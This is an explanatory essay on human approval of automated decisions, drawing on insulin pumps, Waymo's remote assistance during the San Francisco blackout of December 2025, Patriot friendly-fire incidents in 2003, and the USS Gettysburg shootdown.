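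People seem more willing to keep using newer systems. According to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, large studies of the 780G, Control-IQ and two other systems all found that users kept automatic dosing on for a median of more than 80% of the time. *Real-World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, published in July 2026, followed 80 children and adolescents with a newer pump, and only four stopped using it within six months. The comparison with early 670G users is rough because the groups were different and the sensors had also improved.

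### Clinic reviews and United States rules

A clinician who sees a patient every three months can't inspect the roughly 26,000 adjustments the pump makes between visits. The patient or pump uploads the data, and software summarises it. For example, Glooko's *How do I view the system details data from my Omnipod 5* explains how to see which mode delivered the insulin over a chosen period.

NHS Forth Valley's guide gives clinicians targets for reviewing Control-IQ: automation on for more than 90% of the time, glucose in range for more than 70%, below range for less than 4% and above it for less than 25%. It also asks them to compare the boluses the patient gave with those the pump gave automatically. If the pump gave a large share, the patient may be forgetting to announce meals. The clinician can then discuss this with the patient or change a setting, and the new setting applies to every later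 dose.

Averages can hide dangerous episodes, though. Four per cent of a day is about 58 minutes. A patient whose glucose dips slightly for a few minutes each day could have the same monthly figure as one who had a single night of dangerously low glucose, so the clinician also needs to look at individual episodes.

FDA created a category for this kind of software when it authorised Control-IQ in December 2019. The category covers "interoperable" controllers, which can work with sensors and pumps from other companies. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) normally allows a controller to use only sensors and pumps that FDA has cleared for this purpose. It also requires the manufacturer to show through a human factors study that the intended users can operate the controller safely, and to provide a training plan for patients and healthcare providers.

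The manufacturer also has to show that treatment stays safe when communication fails and when it returns. Each manufacturer proposes its own fallback dose and waiting time, and FDA judges whether the evidence is adequate, so Insulet's 20 minutes and one hour don't apply to every pump. This approach allows for differences between pumps, but patients who change products have to learn another set of rules.

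The controller must log the commands it sends, the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, alarms, users' acknowledgements, and each loss or return of a connection. An investigator can use this log to tell whether the pump received a command before the link failed, or whether an alarm sounded. But an acknowledgement shows only that somebody pressed a button, and that person may have been half asleep and not tested their blood.

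The human factors requirement has a similar weakness. A study can show that people can follow the instructions, but the record of the 670G shows how many may later decide the work isn't worth it. FDA can require data collection after a product goes on sale if it considers this necessary. For a pump that relies on its wearer to answer alarms, that data should include how often wearers answer and how many turn the automation off.

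## Robotaxis and remote staff: the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, so it usually has no local operator, unlike an insulin pump, whose wearer always has the controls within reach. When the car's software is unsure, it sends a question to a remote worker who serves many other cars too. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led so many cars from Alphabet's self-driving company, Waymo, to request help at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

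### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is advice or approval sent to an automated vehicle that keeps control of its own driving, whereas in remote driving a person steers and brakes over the link. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, replied that its staff can only offer information or advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

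According to Waymo's reply to Markey, a car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request, which the system assigns to a free agent with the right certification. The agent reviews the request, answers, and returns to the pool, usually within seconds. Some requests ask only whether the car is empty or clean, while others ask for a path around an obstacle. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and usually solves it before the agent answers. It can also reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one example from the reply, an agent suggested a path, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter it.

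Waymo's agents don't watch the cars continuously, so they take part only in decisions that a car refers to them. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, it had used this tool only in training. Tesla's staff have more control and can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

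A slow answer does little harm if the car can decide by itself in the meantime. At some dark traffic lights on 20 December, however, Waymo's cars waited for confirmation before they went on, which made the confirmation an approval point.

### Staff numbers and latency

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars and about 34 rides per agent per hour. If every ride produced one request and each took 30 seconds, an agent would be busy for 17 minutes of the hour.

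The ratio could therefore be adequate on an ordinary day. Nobody outside the companies can check, because all seven refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff step in. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, since the cars resolve most of them unaided. That is a fair objection to scoring autonomy this way, but regulators would still need the number to judge whether 70 agents are enough.

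The companies were more open about latency. Markey's office collected these one-way figures:

| Company | Reported one-way latency |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms in general, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | Median of about 150 ms for staff in the US and 250 ms for staff abroad |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

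The report treats this spread as a safety risk and criticises Waymo for having about half of its agents in the Philippines. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Waymo replies that its cars avoid collisions without help and that the average request takes "a matter of seconds", including the agent's thinking time.

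Waymo has the stronger argument here. Using staff abroad adds about a fifth of a second to the round trip, a small part of a wait of several seconds. The delay could still matter if an agent approved a path through moving traffic, so the car has to check the advice against what its sensors show when the advice arrives.

### The evening of 20 December

A major outage at PG&E, the local electricity company, began at 1:09 pm, according to Smart Cities Dive. It peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers without power, and PG&E traced it to a substation fire. Waymo had been detecting some dark traffic lights since about noon.

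Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, a car requested confirmation from a remote agent before going. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

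The rest can be reconstructed from two later filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and the city's transport agency submitted the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
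| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to return cars to its depots because some of its own facilities have lost power; 911 dispatchers begin calling its hotline at about this time |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about the ambulance, and call again at 5:55 pm to ask when its field team will arrive |
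| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sends robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that fully blocks Grant Avenue, and is still on hold at 5:53 pm |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that evening |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and the calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Meanwhile, the city's emergency operators were handling about 40% more calls than on an average day.

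The transport agency counted 42 robotaxi incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The agency expects its records miss many incidents because its staff were busy keeping services running. It also warns that it can't cleanly separate harm done by the cars from harm done by the blackout.

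The city was already dealing with a Waymo car at the substation at 2:20 pm. Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, and that may still be true of the fleet as a whole. An emergency on 8 June 2025 had been an earlier warning. Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

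The firefighters stood beside the car but couldn't just drive it away. According to SFMTA, crews first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control to the crew. This procedure can leave crews waiting for the company to answer before they can take control, and the company is hard to reach when it is overloaded. A way to move the car without calling would give crews a fallback, although Waymo would have to prevent thieves from using it.

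### 1,593 stops by 829 cars

Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events" between noon and 11 pm, in an area where 829 of its cars operated for at least part of that time. The regulator defines such an event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car can't proceed without outside help. One car can have several in an evening, and 1,593 stops among 829 cars would average 1.9 each. Several accounts of the blackout, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, describe this count of stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

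Waymo had initially refused to disclose the number. At a conference on 9 January, its representative cited trade secrets, which drew "skeptical chuckles" from the audience, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the number three weeks later.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car, and SFMTA infers that there were as many as 64 such cases. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved two cars. The city has records of first responders moving at least four.

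The total of 1,593 stops overstates the problem at traffic lights, because it includes cars held up by jams, other drivers or ordinary merging. But it also leaves out every stop of less than two minutes and counts a three-minute wait the same as a forty-minute one. San Francisco can't tell how many stops blocked a bus or a fire engine, because Waymo treats their durations and locations as confidential. Waymo's total of 7,000 successful crossings doesn't show how serious the problem was either, since a car that waited ten minutes at a junction and then crossed it could appear in both totals.

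Failed mobile networks may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson blamed some of the delays on the outage's scale and its "impact on local connectivity", according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). Waymo blamed a spike in requests in its blog post the next day and in its January filing, neither of which mentioned connectivity.

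The backlog is therefore the better-documented cause, and poor connections probably made some delays worse. The timing doesn't help much to separate the two. Requests surged at about 5 pm, roughly when the sun sets in San Francisco in late December, so the junctions were becoming harder to read. But mobile masts on backup batteries may also fail a few hours into a power cut. Waymo could separate the two causes by publishing how many requests reached its staff and how many didn't.

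### How a backlog grows

Waymo hasn't published how many requests arrived per minute or how many agents could answer them, so the figures here are invented. If 20 agents each take 30 seconds per request, together they clear 40 requests a minute. If 80 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute and reaches 200 after five minutes. A new request then waits 200 ÷ 40 = 5 minutes before an agent looks at it.

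| Requests per minute | Backlog after five minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Little or none | Usually seconds |
| 44 | 20 | 30 seconds |
| 60 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 80 | 200 | 5 minutes |

The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 20 a minute after five minutes, the agents reduce the backlog by 20 a minute and clear it in another ten minutes. If the ordinary load is 36 a minute, they reduce it by only four a minute and need 50 minutes. A company whose agents are almost fully occupied on normal days therefore recovers slowly from a surge.

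A small team can serve many cars because the cars usually run into difficulty at different times. If requests are independent and average 30 a minute, the number per minute has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5. The agents would occasionally receive more than 40 requests in a minute, but 80 would be about nine standard deviations above the average, so a planner who assumed independence could ignore that possibility. A blackout makes requests correlated because a single fire causes hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason.

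The 80 requests a minute can't continue indefinitely, because a car waiting at one junction can't ask about the next. Suppose there are 800 cars, and each sends a request once for every ten minutes it spends driving. At the start, they send 80 a minute. When B cars are waiting, only 800 − B are driving, and the queue stops growing when their requests match the 40 a minute that the agents can clear:

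(800 − B) / 10 = 40

B = 400

Each request then takes about ten minutes. With this correction, the queue is about 157 cars after five minutes, instead of 200, and about 380 after half an hour. The size of the fleet limits the queue, but only because half the cars are stopped at any moment.

Real streets can be worse than this model because a stopped car also holds up the vehicles behind it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in images from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suspected that companies lack good systems for sorting and reassigning requests when demand exceeds capacity. He labelled this as speculation, but the mechanism is plausible. If one robotaxi is stuck behind another, answering the rear car achieves nothing until the front car moves. Agents who take requests in order of arrival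 can therefore waste time on cars that cannot move while a car blocking an ambulance is still waiting for help.

In the example, the company would need 40 agents instead of 20 to keep up with 80 requests a minute, and the extra agents would have little to do on most days. The company can also reduce demand. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary, as well as adding staff or moving work between centres.

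Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. In the illustration, most of the queue forms in the first half hour, which supports his point about timing. But suspending rides doesn't remove the cars already on the road, and the city's reports peaked after the suspension, so an operator needs somewhere to send the cars as well as a rule for when to suspend service.

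### Whether stopping in traffic is a safe fallback

A stationary car can't drive into cross traffic. Spencer Penn, a former Waymo product manager, made a similar argument to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, saying it would have been worse if the cars had kept driving aimlessly and caused damage. He said the cars "took the safe option and pulled over", but many of them stopped in the middle of traffic.

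The "minimal risk condition" is the engineering term for the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle reaches when it can't continue its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard definitions should set minimum requirements for this condition. Under those definitions, a "level 4" vehicle has to reach it without human help, while a "level 3" vehicle may rely on a person to take over when it asks. Smith thinks level 3 would arguably be the more accurate label for a car that pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver wouldn't, and stays there until a remote worker replies.

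The label matters less than how long the car can safely stand there. A pause of a few seconds before a dark junction is ordinary caution. After several minutes, drivers begin to swerve around the car or a bus gets stuck behind it, and the delay may affect people who have never used a robotaxi, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance on 20 December. A company that counts only collisions will miss this harm. Waymo says its cars have had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers would have had. Even if that figure is right, it leaves out harm from delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

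Waymo's descriptions of its own system point to a more specific fault. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that a car that can't maintain a stable connection finds a suitable place to pull over. In its filing on the blackout, it says that cars that asked for confirmation waited until an agent dealt with the request. If the software followed both descriptions, a car would have tried to pull over if it lost its connection, but would have stayed at the junction if the connection worked and the agent was too busy to respond.

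The car should therefore use its fallback action when no answer comes in time, whether the link has failed or the staff are busy. A timeout alone wouldn't be enough, as with Friday, the Electric Elves meeting agent, because the car also needs something sensible to do next. It might cross the junction slowly as at a four-way stop, turn into a side street, or park at the next free kerb. It could also ask earlier, while it can still pull over, as a car approaching a railway crossing should.

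Pulling over isn't always right either. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the short video clips that reached the remote assistance centre in the first minutes showed the collision but not the dragging. Footage of the dragging became available to Cruise only in the early hours of the next morning. The car had finished moving within seconds, so a remote worker who had to receive a request, study the scene and reply could hardly have prevented the dragging.

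A robotaxi's fallback action has to depend on why it stopped. Pulling over would have helped at many dark junctions in 2025, but it was dangerous for the Cruise car to do so with a person underneath it. After hitting a pedestrian, a car should stay put until someone at the scene has looked under it, almost regardless of how much traffic it blocks.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

During the blackout, remote staff answered too late, but a prompt answer can also be wrong. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But his office cites an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board into a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended (case HWY26FH007). The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker.

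The car's ability to reject advice is a safeguard only when it has good evidence against the advice. If it detects a cyclist entering the suggested path, it can refuse to move. But when it requests help because it can't interpret a scene reliably, it has little basis for rejecting the reply, so the safeguard is weakest where the car most needs help.

The senator's report doesn't answer its own questions about whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. Half of Waymo's agents hold a Philippine licence, although the company trains them on local road rules. Latency seems unlikely to be the cause at the speeds Waymo reports, because a school bus normally keeps its stop sign out for much longer than a quarter of a second.

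Pressure to answer quickly may also cause errors. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time. After a mistake, it immediately suspends the agent's certification and requires retraining, which gives agents a strong reason to be careful. Nobody outside the company can tell how agents balance speed and care when hundreds of requests are waiting. Approval fatigue may add to the risk of errors.

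Tuberculosis clinics can guard against a similar problem by letting staff add a laboratory test but not cancel one. A robotaxi company could likewise let one agent tell a car to keep waiting behind a school bus, but require a second agent, or clear sensor evidence, before the car passes it. The extra check would lengthen the queue, so it makes sense only for the few questions where wrongly answering "yes" could kill someone.

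Waymo's software, rather than its remote staff, caused some of the school bus violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* describes a separate recall in December 2025 of more than 3,000 of the company's automated driving systems. The software could decide to go around a stopped bus because it calculated that the vehicle might be in the bus's way.

### Waymo's changes and the restrictions of 2026

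Waymo has since made two changes to address the backlog. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout. With that context, cars there need fewer confirmations and can cross junctions more decisively.

Marking a region is a form of advance approval, in which people make much of the decision for the whole area shortly before cars need it, rather than at each junction when a car asks. In the illustration, if three-quarters of the cars no longer needed to ask, requests would fall from 80 a minute to 20, which the same 20 agents could handle easily. But fewer people would look at individual junctions, and one mistaken setting could affect hundreds of cars at once. Junctions on the edge of a blackout deserve particular care because some signals there still work.

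At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the communication failures. Its representatives said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given hotline staff more training and created a triage system to deal with the most urgent problems first, according to KQED and SFCTA. Asked about agents in the Philippines, product director Chinmay Jain said their location "had no implications" for the outage and that Waymo could add remote assistance as demand required.

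Jain is probably right about the location. His point about supply is harder to accept, since that system had just failed to meet demand. The representatives couldn't say how many staff Waymo had added for surges. They also declined to disclose how long cars had blocked traffic, and wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software. That last request seems reasonable, because the city could then send the messages without waiting on hold. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, but that person still needs a way to move the car.

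In its January filing, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the state's new robotaxi rules. San Francisco wants those rules to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and the release of data on stops. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for major failures. The city's proposal for exercises is especially useful because an operator can't learn from ordinary days how its staff will cope when every car sends the same query.

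Most of Waymo's regulatory trouble later in 2026 came from cars that misread the road. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that the company recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. At least 13 such incidents had occurred in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix.

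In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving across the US. On 19 November, it filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. As of 20 November, Waymo was still working on the remedy, and these events had caused no collisions or injuries. Federal regulators had also opened a new inquiry into whether an earlier software update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses.

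More remote staff wouldn't solve this problem, since a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't ask about it.

The other November recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, as police officers did in San Francisco during the blackout. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. Recognizing hand signals better would help in the next blackout, because an officer at the junction can see the whole scene and direct a car without waiting for a remote agent.

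## Patriot missile crews in 2003: local approval with little time

The crew of a Patriot battery, a US Army unit that shoots down aircraft and missiles, works on the spot but knows the sky mainly through symbols on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people on board, although a human could have prevented each launch.

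### From radar track to launch

A battery's radar follows each object it detects as a "track", and a computer classifies the object from its flight path and other features, including its reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. The battery sends the query as a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If a track meets the criteria for a hostile missile, the crew sees the symbol for one.

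Whether a Patriot system needs an operator's approval to fire depends on its mode, according to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley adds that automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence the computer's choices short of stopping it.

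Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules by hand, without machine learning. The 2003 incidents are evidence about people who must judge a machine's advice quickly, but they don't show how often a modern trained model would misread a track.

The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step. Hawley says the Army came out of the war trusting the mode too much, then reduced its crews' training and experience.

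### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings. At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

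The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. The new symbol indicated a missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the track, got no reply and launched. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

The crew had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed it to fire in self-defence. Several things could have revealed the mistake:

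| Evidence that could have helped | Why the crew didn't have it |
|---|---|
| A reply to the encrypted IFF signal | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave its crew no warning |
| A reply to the unencrypted IFF signal, which all coalition aircraft used | The battery hadn't loaded the codes |
| The wider air picture from battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
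| A change in the Tornado's flight path | The crew fired before the computer could reclassify the track |

The board thought the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had seen the wider air picture. The board also counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although it is less clear that they made a difference, since a power failure might have prevented both kinds of reply.

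The crew was fully trained and at the controls, with no long-distance link to slow it down. But it had almost no evidence beyond the radar track and missing reply that the computer had also used, so its agreement added little to the computer's classification. Local operators can usually see the situation directly, but nobody in the battery could see the Tornado.

The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it may have seemed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in that campaign at about 4,000 to 1. If IFF failed on, for example, 1% of friendly flights, then for every enemy missile there would be 40 friendly aircraft that didn't reply. Patriot would have to use flight path to distinguish the missile from those aircraft, and its criteria for doing so were very broad. They covered anti-radiation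 missiles from all over the world, and the board of inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The crew were less likely to have doubts because their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. Other people's earlier decisions also put the Tornado at risk. It followed procedures for returning aircraft that didn't take the Patriot batteries' positions into account. There was a separate procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the aircrew could use it only if they knew the IFF had failed.

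### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries kept the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone ordered a launcher back to "ready", so that order became an approval point.

In April, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the Patriot missile's own seeker searched for the nonexistent target and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White.

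The director had approved a launch without intending to. He either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An approval point doesn't help if the person giving the order doesn't recognise it as an approval. A separate "fire" command would have been safer than "ready", whose effect depended on a setting at another site.

The missile could still have been aborted after launch, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting it. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and attributes the board's reasoning to hindsight bias. His objection is reasonable, because someone would have had to recognise a false track within seconds, after training that encouraged them to believe it.

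In another incident, a US pilot took a Patriot battery for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The pilot, too, was well placed to act but had the wrong information.

### Two reviews and a disagreement

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operation was also largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly aircraft.

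The 2003 figures show how a low error rate can still be dangerous. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 flights. But Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of its 11 engagements were mistakes. A crew could correctly believe that the system was usually right, but all nine real targets were ballistic missiles, so that record gave little reason to trust an alert for an anti-radiation missile.

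The board called for more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley is more pessimistic. An Army general asked him how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment.

Hawley's account fits the board of inquiry's findings, though he had a stake in it because he had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, since the crew will approve whatever the system recommends. This helps explain why putting a person in the loop may not be enough.

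Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, and to train on difficult cases instead of routine drills. After 2003, the Army added checks to the launch process and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that the Army didn't lengthen the training substantially, and that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests of software updates.

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot incidents as one of four cases to support a theory that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. Hawley similarly complains that the Pentagon usually tests how people use a system only when it is nearly finished and hard to change. By then, training may have to compensate for a confusing design.

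### Experiments on approval under time pressure

Automation bias isn't limited to soldiers or to health workers who can't read X-rays. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Under "management by consent", a person must approve the machine's actions before it takes them.

Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when time was short. They did particularly badly when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the instruction.

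The participants were experienced professionals working in their own field, so the experiment is fairly close to a missile crew's problem. It also suggests why the F/A-18 director's mistake was easy to make. A person can agree with a goal, such as getting the launchers ready, and overlook what the machine will do to achieve it.

Giving the person a veto instead makes it hard to decide when to intervene. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this "dilemma of management by exception" in a planned form of air traffic control, in which aircraft choose more of their own paths and controllers step in only when necessary. Controllers who step in early may have little evidence of a problem, but if they wait for better evidence, they may have too little time to solve it. A Patriot operator in automatic mode faces the same choice and has perhaps a minute to make it.

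Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied time pressure itself in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using members of the public recruited online. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the advice before answering, while others had to answer on their own first and could change their answer after seeing it.

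In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers on the screen in two of them. The timer recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, about as long as the Patriot crew had, but participants could take longer. Each pair of figures gives the result without and then with time pressure:

| Type of help | Average score (1 = always best) | Seconds per puzzle | Share of bad advice followed |
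|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 / 0.59 | 63 / 41 | – |
| Advice first | 0.74 / 0.72 | 48 / 39 | 51% / 56% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.75 / 0.75 | 65 / 56 | 37% / 42% |

"Bad" advice here includes the second-best medicine. The rise from 51% to 56% could be due to chance. Participants also tended to keep working quickly after the timers disappeared, which made timed and untimed work harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, assigning 316 people to work either with or without timers for the whole 20 minutes. In that experiment, people who saw the advice first followed significantly more bad advice under time pressure.

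In the first experiment, people with advice scored well above those without it, even though they accepted about half of the bad recommendations. The researchers set how often the adviser was wrong, whereas a Patriot crew couldn't know how often an alert for an anti-radiation missile was false.

Asking people to form their own view first seems to reduce uncritical agreement, but under time pressure it added 17 seconds per puzzle. This step would have taken more than a quarter of the Patriot crew's minute, and would have helped only if the crew had something to base its own view on. The study used puzzles about aliens and nobody in it was under attack, so the exact percentages shouldn't guide the design of a weapon. However, the direction of the effect agrees with Olson and Sarter's findings.

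### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

More than 20 years later, the crew of the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea, with much more help around them than the Patriot battery had. The ship was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, it fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

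The ship had identified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, a Yemeni group that had attacked the ships earlier that night. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

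TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group.

The Patriot crew knew that its communications equipment hadn't arrived, whereas the Gettysburg's crew believed its identification systems were working. The Gettysburg's situation is arguably worse, because a crew that knows it lacks information can at least try to compensate. This mistake is easy to make when a display looks the same whether a jet hasn't replied or the ship's own equipment has failed. If the equipment is unreliable, the screen should say so next to the affected track, where the person deciding whether to fire will see it.

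The Gettysburg case also complicates the lesson from 2003, because some of the missing information was available nearby. At about the time of the first launch, the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a supposed cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But the watch officer responsible did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so the order came too late to prevent either launch.

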